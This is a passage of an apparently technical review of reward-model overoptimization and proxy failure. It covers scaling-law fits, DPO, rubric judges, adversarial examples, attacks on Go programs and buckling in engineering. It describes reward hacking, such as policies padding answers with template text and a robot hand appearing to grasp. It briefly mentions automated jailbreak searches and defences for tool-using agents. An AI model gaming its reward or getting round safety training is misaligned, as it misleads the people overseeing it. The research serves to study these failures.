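Ordinary testing may not reveal such a shift. Researchers usually check a correction on a fixed set of outputs, where the corrected bias has disappeared by design. The paper proves that this check cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The proof compares four reference policies, with the same proxy, correction, true reward and test set. After optimization, the correction removes the bias without side effects in one case. In another, it raises the true reward but also strengthens a second bias. In the other two, it lowers the true reward, with a second bias in only one of them. The test results are identical in all four cases, even if the testers know the true reward of every output in the set.

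Two published corrections for length bias gave mixed results when the researchers retested them with best-of-n. One reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and length bias remained in those comparisons. Four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers to general instructions. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers, and with one of them the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points. The other correction improved results for four of the five reward models.

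The paper recommends testing a correction on the outputs of the policy trained with it, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, though these tests can detect only the biases that someone has thought to measure. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, 12 measured an improvement in the optimized policy without tracking the other biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Retraining on the latest policy's outputs, as Wolf and colleagues did, at least collects labels on the outputs where a new bias would appear.

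## Does the true objective fall or level off? Reward model experiments

The three explanations predict different curves for the true objective as optimization pressure grows, and experiments with reward models can test some of those predictions.

| Cause of divergence | Predicted true objective |
|---|---|
| Independent errors with light tails | Keeps rising or levels off while the proxy score pulls ahead |
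| Independent errors with much heavier tails than the true value | Rises, then falls back towards its starting level but not below it |
| Extrapolation beyond the checked inputs | Follows the proxy closely at first, then can fall without limit |
| Omitted goods that compete for resources | Rises while there are spare resources, then can fall, sometimes below its starting level |

Errors that depend on quality can produce any of these curves, so a curve can rule out an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. Experiments with a gold reward model are also a weak test of omission. The proxy receives the same text as the gold model and is trained on the gold model's labels of overall quality, so the experimenters don't deliberately omit anything. A small proxy may still fail to learn some features that the gold model uses, and Gao and colleagues compare these features to the omitted attributes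 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### Two fitted curves

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. In most of their runs, the policy was a language model from the GPT-3 family with 1.2 billion parameters. It wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. Gao's team trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized the policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations.

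If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that best fitted the rise and fall of the gold reward were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d),

where α and β take different values for each method and proxy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted their new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence. That formula also can't be exactly right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

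### Finding the turning point

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its value is α²/(4β). (One chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak value, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its value is β exp(α/β − 1).

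The coefficients in this example are illustrative.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 1 and 0.2 | 0.54 and 0.18 |
| KL divergence at the turning point | 6.25 nats | 55 nats |
| Peak gold reward | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Gold reward at twice that divergence | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At twice the KL divergence of the turning point, the best-of-n curve is 17% below its peak and the other is 8% below, whatever the coefficients.

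The number of draws required also protects best-of-n from over-optimization. In the example, the true objective peaks at about 1,400 draws. Losing 17% of the peak value would take about 730,000 draws, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the divergence takes only about 40% more training.

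The turning point for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 10% lower, the turning point would move from 55 nats to 106. The same change would move the best-of-n turning point from 6.25 nats to only 7.7.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and explain the differences with β alone. These trends let them estimate the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

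More training data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

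Increasing the policy's size had little effect on how quickly it exploited the proxy. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Both policies are small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy.

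Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower divergence, which had the same effect as stopping training early. It therefore helps if it happens to hold the policy near the point where gold reward peaks, but it doesn't help developers find that point. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

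### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

The turning points in the example are at 6.25 nats for best-of-n and 55 nats for reinforcement learning, but this does not mean that reinforcement learning is nine times safer, because the two methods accumulate KL divergence differently. Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own outputs, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already changed, and some of the movement is unrelated to the reward. For example, a policy might drift towards one of two synonyms that both models score equally, which adds KL divergence without changing either score. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence, as with the million-point output.

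When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

### Noise or extrapolation?

Gao and colleagues link α to noise and β to extrapolation. They start from the proxy score, which rises roughly linearly with d. If errors were normal and independent, the gold reward would also rise linearly, but with a lower slope. They therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to noise, and the downward bend mostly to extrapolation. β falls steadily as proxies get larger, which fits this view, since larger models may extrapolate better.

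The argument is plausible but doesn't exclude other causes. Larger proxies might have fewer errors concentrated on bad answers, which would lower β without any change in extrapolation. The estimate of noise is also rough, because a straight line did not fit the proxy scores well enough to predict them at higher divergence. Heavy-tailed independent errors could also produce a peak. They could not push the gold reward below zero, where both formulas eventually put it. But in the best-of-n example the formula falls below zero only after 200 billion draws, so an experiment with 60,000 cannot show this difference directly. Retraining with labels for the latest policy's answers reduced overoptimization, which is better evidence for extrapolation than the shape of these curves.

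### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train a policy directly on human comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the policy that maximizes a score under a KL penalty and solves it for the score. This gives any policy an implied score for each answer, equal to the penalty weight times log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied scores agree with the comparisons.

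Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose between each model's summaries and those in the dataset, and its choices served as the true objective. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Many runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

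The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore show a rise and a fall but do not favour either formula. The smallest models began to overoptimize almost immediately, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

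There is no separate proxy here for the policy to exploit, so Rafailov and colleagues looked for the cause in what the comparisons don't determine. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. If the reference policy makes these two equally likely, DPO requires only that they stay equally likely. They could have 50% of the probability each, or 1% each, with 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial environment with one recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

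This is a form of extrapolation, and accuracy on the comparisons did not reveal it. Among models of the same size, those whose implied scores predicted preferences more accurately did not write noticeably better summaries.

### How much improvement the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the formula that the earlier experiments lacked for the effect of the amount of training data. They conclude that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

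In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs of answers, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. A policy then uses the comparisons to pick a relevant answer, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that has no information about rewards. Its average gain can be at most

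σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K holds because the reference policy rarely picks answers with rewards far above the average. Its choices are independent of the rewards, so the rewards of its answers are normally distributed around the average. A standard inequality about KL divergence then shows that the new policy's gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

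M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared answer could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers ranks them all, and the policy can then favour the highest-ranked relevant ones. When both K and the amount of useful data are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

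Suppose σ is 1 and every answer is relevant. However large K is, the gain can't exceed 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons, or 5.2 with 300,000. If K is only 2 nats, the limit is 2 standard deviations in both cases.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80%, and one in M 57%.

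The results therefore clearly show that returns to data diminish fast, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. The √log M form fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The difference would matter for a long-range forecast. Another thousandfold increase in data would add 0.85 times the improvement seen over the whole tested range if √log M is right, and 1.11 times if log M is.

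Under either formula, gold reward rises slowly as data is added. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55, and doubling the data again would increase it to 3.65. The researchers raised M by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the variety of prompts may have contributed as much to the improvement as the number of comparisons.

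They also reweighted the sampled answers as an optimal policy with a KL penalty would, and got nearly identical results. But they did not train a policy or use human preferences. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed. Theirs were not quite normal, though this did not noticeably harm the fit.

### A ceiling is not a fall

The bound levels off as K grows, whereas the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell. These results are compatible because the bound limits what any policy could gain from the data, and a policy optimized against a particular proxy can do much worse.

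In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy score. Raising K gives the optimizer more policies to choose from, so the best proxy score and the corresponding gold reward can only rise or stay the same. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy for the optimizer's curse. With it, the true objective levels off when the data support no further improvement.

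A fall therefore requires a proxy that differs from this ideal, such as a neural network that gives high scores to answers unlike any in its training data. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM), arguing that a higher limit risks overoptimization. In their model, however, the extra divergence would neither help nor harm. It does harm when the proxy is overconfident, and the formula has no term for overconfidence.

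### Rubrics and AI judges

In the medical and science runs by Yang and colleagues, which used newer models and a different kind of proxy, the gold score fell while the training judge's score kept rising. The same pattern appeared at three model sizes. The last column of the table shows runs in which the researchers left a random half of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, a method they call rubric dropout.

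| Task and model size | Peak gold score | Average, steps 400–600 | Average with half the criteria hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

The peak is the highest of about 30 test scores, so the optimizer's curse probably makes it a little too high. That could explain part of the 3- to 5-point declines in the medical runs, but not the 16- to 22-point declines in science. Almost every result comes from a single training run.

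At step 600 of the largest medical run, the training judge accepted 88% of the criteria and the gold judge 49%. Nearly all the disagreements were criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, with the reverse happening for only 2.5% of criteria. These one-sided errors alone do not identify the cause, because random noise would also lead to them. It would produce errors in both directions before training, but selection for high scores would favour the generous ones. Late in training, all the science answers ran up to the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which is a more specific clue to the cause.

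Rubric dropout hardly changed the peak scores but reduced the later decline in most runs, which gives some evidence about the cause. If a template is rewarded because of one generic criterion, hiding that criterion half the time makes the template a less reliable way to get reward. But rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so another criterion may still reward the template. Hiding similar criteria together raised the gold score further for both tasks at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most had the opposite effect, and the largest medical model ended up slightly worse than with the ordinary rubric.

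Both judges graded the test answers against the same rubrics, so the measured fall comes from how the training judge applied the criteria. Any harm from what the rubrics omit would be additional.

### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the size difference is meant to imitate real training, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully. But two reward models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. If both overrate the same answers, the gold reward will keep rising while quality falls. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real preferences.

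In one of their examples, a gold model makes such a mistake on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it returned a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in roads, which got 0.55. The gold model gave a higher score to the wrong answer, so anyone relying on it would count the change as an improvement. This is one case, and scores for individual questions were much more erratic than the averages, but it shows how optimization can exploit errors in the gold model too.

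*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared human and simulated preferences. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons by paid annotators and had people judge the results, then repeated the process with AI annotators. With human comparisons, quality rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. A varied group of AI annotators with added random errors reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 annotator did not, even though it agreed with the majority of human annotators slightly more often than the varied group did. The GPT-4 results implied that developers could safely optimize for much longer.

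The single GPT-4 annotator was far more consistent than people are, which the researchers suspect made its labels easier to learn from. GPT-4 also judged the results, so the lack of a fall could mean that the proxy was better or that GPT-4 failed to detect the decline. Human judgments give some evidence that the proxy was better. One model trained on the GPT-4 labels won 50% of comparisons against a fixed competitor, up from 44% before optimization, while a model trained on the noisier simulated labels won 43%. Label noise probably makes overoptimization worse, but overoptimization can happen without it, since Gao and colleagues saw a fall with labels that contained no random errors.

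Human judgements had shown a fall before the experiments with gold models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the policies the researchers finally used.

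School maths problems have known answers, so solutions can be checked without a gold model or human preferences. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used a 6-billion-parameter model to score candidate solutions and kept the highest-scoring one. The share of problems solved rose up to 400 candidates per problem, or about 5 nats, and then declined. True performance can therefore fall even when it is measured reliably, and the fall can begin well within the amount of search that developers can run.

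Where no such answer exists, human labels are themselves a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. An experiment that treated the human evaluators' approval as the true objective would have counted this as a success.

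## How close to ordinary inputs do the failures lie? Adversarial examples

On the extrapolation view, a proxy's large errors lie far from the inputs that people checked, so developers can avoid them by keeping the search close to ordinary inputs. This fails if every ordinary input has an error right beside it. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. A classifier gives an image a score for each class, as a proxy for whether the image shows that class. Researchers have searched for and found images that score highly for a class they don't show, both far from ordinary photographs and very close to them.

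The close ones are adversarial examples, ordinary inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice.

### The first results

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They found a barely visible one for every network and every image they tried. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, such changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

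Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, while larger random noise never did, so the weak points were not just accidents of a single training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a front that convinces visitors only while they stay on the usual route.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement to stay close to a real image and searched for whatever scored highest for each class. Their program altered images at random, kept the best-scoring ones and repeated the process. A digit classifier was soon 99.99% confident that patterns resembling television static were digits. For a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes, the search produced abstract patterns that the classifier labelled with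 a median confidence of 88%, similar to its confidence on natural images. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, because the score rewards whatever distinguishes a class from the others, even if the whole object isn't there.

These fooling images fit the extrapolation view, since they are optima of a class score and look like nothing in the training data. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit classifier to put fooling images in a separate class, the search found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining.

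### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a simple calculation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Let each weight be either m or −m, and let each input change by a small amount ε.

If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 150,528 × εm. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by √150,528 × εm, or 388εm. The aligned change therefore moves the score 388 times as much, although no input changes by more.

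The table gives the effects for ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The calculations treat pixel values as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so the third row is only a rough guide.

| Source of the difference | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| A typical random change | 1.5m |
| The best of a billion random changes | about 9m |
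| The standard deviation among ordinary images | 97m |
| The aligned change | 590m |

Changing every input by the smallest possible amount, each in the right direction, moves the score six times as far as ordinary images typically differ in score. The chance that a random change has even a tenth of this effect is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Ordinary variation will therefore in practice never reveal the problem, but a search that can work out the sign of each weight finds this change in one step.

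A change to the input that alters the classifier's answer causes an error only if the true category stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 textbook, considers the case where the true category also depends on a weighted sum. If the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction, a change that alters the classifier's answer will usually alter the true category too. If the angle between them is large, a small step can cross the classifier's boundary without coming near the true boundary. The angle plays the same role in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry of reward functions.

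Goodfellow and colleagues found that they could make real networks misclassify inputs by treating the networks as linear, even though they are not. On handwritten digits, changes chosen this way gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. Including such examples in its training cut the rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as the calculation predicts, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

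*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and there were more bends in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This refutes the claim that networks are linear over the distances involved. It is weaker evidence against the idea that small effects add up, since a score can keep rising through many bends. But the calculation doesn't explain why training produces networks that are so sensitive to patterns people ignore.

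### Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that help to predict the class but that people never notice. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use these patterns, even though a small change to the image can reverse them.

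To test this, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version, the new class was random. In the other, all the images from one class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on features a person could recognize would misclassify the ordinary images.

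| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network could only have learned from the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images and predict their class. This is closer to Goodhart's original observation about money than to extrapolation. The relation between pattern and class is real and holds on new data, but it fails when someone uses the pattern to control the network's answer.

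Later work disputes how general this is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one network. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds exist, because another researcher had built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Their experiment shows that predictive but fragile patterns cause some of the failures, but not how many.

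### Rare errors that lie close to everything

One explanation for adversarial examples relies on geometry rather than on special patterns in the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search restricted to the spheres still found errors. These were on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

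They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million only raises this to 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

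A simpler network shows how a model can be nearly perfect on average and wrong at the extremes. It computes a weighted sum of a point's squared coordinates and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 were outside that range. Gilmer and colleagues still estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, because a typical point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates and the errors in the weights average out. But if one weight is 1.2, the network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere that lies on that coordinate's axis, because the sum is 1.2.

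They then trained the same kind of network starting from weights that were all correct. The average loss, which training minimizes, kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

Geometry limits the distance to errors less tightly on real images than on the spheres. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% on handwritten digits, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, so geometry alone does not force the errors to be as close as they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the spheres result as a warning and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

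Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, connect adversarial examples to fooling images. They estimate the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard network with 150,528 input values, the region extended over more than 130,000 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied along only about 20. Most images in the region look like noise. If the region fills nearly all of the space, every photograph is close to an image that the network confidently misclassifies.

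Across 18 networks for CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions of confidently classified inputs. The most robust network's regions still had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a small change is enough, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise, which raises the measured dimension. The high dimension is supposed to explain why the distance is short, but it would then be partly a result of that short distance.

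### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs are a harder test, since they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, trained mainly against itself. It chooses moves by looking ahead for positions where its network estimates a high chance of winning, so this estimate is its proxy for winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won over 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by getting KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. Letting KataGo examine 10 million positions per move reduced the opponent's win rate only to 72%. Human experts learned the strategy and used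 it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. The updated program defended well against the original opponent, but a new one, trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo, won 91% of games with a different trick.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers. A new one trained with less than 5% of its compute won 81% of games.
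- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and the ring-shaped trick still worked.

The first two win rates are for a KataGo that examined 512 positions per move, already well above the superhuman threshold. More search made the defended programs harder to beat, but one attacker from the alternating rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. The program had learned to handle particular rings but not the general pattern, which people find easy to recognize and defend against once they know about it.

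### How robust current models are

*Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence against known attacks and others then find an attack that gets past it. The lasting gains have come mostly from adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the most robust classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% when an attacker could change each input by up to 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% when an attacker could change each input by up to 4/255. Ordinary models of the same designs averaged 8.5 percentage points higher on unaltered images. Robust training would be expected to lower accuracy in this way if some of a classifier's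 accuracy comes from predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse, though it could also lower accuracy for other reasons.

Resistance to small changes does not guarantee that a classifier agrees with people on larger ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which pairs of robust classifiers gave different answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time on the images made for its pairs. The average had to be 50%, because only one classifier in a pair could match a person's choice. A more informative result is that 17 other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

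For language models, the corresponding failures are prompts that defeat safety training, and automated searches can find them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), four kinds of search succeeded on 45% to 62% of harmful requests against the original model, and on 7% to 25% after the model had trained against an adversarial model that kept adapting to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents that use tools by running a new search against each defence. The defences that held up best restricted where a tool's inputs could come from. This removes some of the search's options without relying on a second imperfect scorer to detect malicious text.

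Reward models have the same weakness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) trained a policy with reinforcement learning to find poor answers that a reward model rates highly. The policy found such answers reliably even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, far larger than those in most overoptimization experiments.

### Would ordinary training find these failures?

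An adversarial example has nearly the same pixel values as an ordinary image but is much less probable, since a camera would almost never produce that exact pattern. The usual limits on optimization, such as a KL penalty or a coverage penalty, measure probability rather than pixel distance. In the spheres experiment, fewer than about one in 10 million random points were errors. A policy that produced only those errors would have a KL divergence of at least 16 nats from random sampling, no matter how close each error was to a typical point. Adversarial examples therefore show that an output can closely resemble good outputs and still be bad, but they don't show that limits on probability are useless.

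Best-of-n would need millions of draws to reach an error that rare. Reinforcement learning can move a policy far enough, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, but not necessarily toward the error. The searches that fool image classifiers usually calculate how changes to the input affect the score. A policy in ordinary training gets scores only for the answers it writes, so an isolated error has no effect on it if none of those answers trigger the error.

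KataGo's training used far more compute than its attackers did but did not discover the ring, so extensive optimization can miss a failure that a targeted search finds with much less compute. But in self-play, both sides keep changing, and KataGo learns to defend against any weakness it finds. A policy trained against a fixed reward model is more like the attacker, which trained against a frozen opponent and could build on every mistake it found.

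Bukharin and colleagues provide the best evidence that ordinary training reaches some of the same failures. They added the poor answers from their search to the reward model's training data, and policies later trained against the improved model did less reward hacking. Correcting those errors would have made little difference if ordinary training never came near them or similar ones. Worst-case searches are therefore useful for finding flaws to repair, but knowing that a bad input exists does little to predict how soon a policy in training will reach it.

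## Is the problem peculiar to learned proxies? Engineering design

Divergence might be mainly a fault of proxies learned from data, since neural networks have odd blind spots. Engineering design offers a way to check, because the proxies used to search for a light structure or an efficient wing are usually formulas or simulations based on physics. Engineers can also measure the true objective fairly directly, for example by loading a structure until it collapses.

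### The strength of a perfect shell

A thin structure under compression can fail long before its material does, by buckling, which is a sudden bend or dent. For a thin sphere under outside pressure, the classical formula for the buckling pressure is

P = 2E(t/R)² / √(3(1 − ν²)),

where t is the thickness of the wall, R is the radius, E is the stiffness of the material and ν measures how much the material bulges sideways when compressed. De, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Gaussian Process–Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework*, apply it to an aluminium shell with a radius of one metre and a wall 2.5 mm thick. The formula gives 0.53 megapascals, about five times atmospheric pressure, whereas the metal would not yield until 1.20.

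The formula is right for a perfect sphere, but real shells are usually much weaker. Thompson (2014), in *Advances in Shell Buckling*, reports that even in careful laboratory tests, compressed spheres and cylinders collapsed at about a quarter of the ideal load. Thompson and Sieber (2015), in *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures*, describe a brass model of the Palomar Observatory's dome that failed at about a quarter of the ideal load, and a large storage sphere that failed at about a tenth. The best shells made by electroplating reached 86% of the ideal load. In the 582 tests that De and colleagues used, the ratio of measured to ideal load ranged from 0.10 to 1.09 and averaged 0.56.

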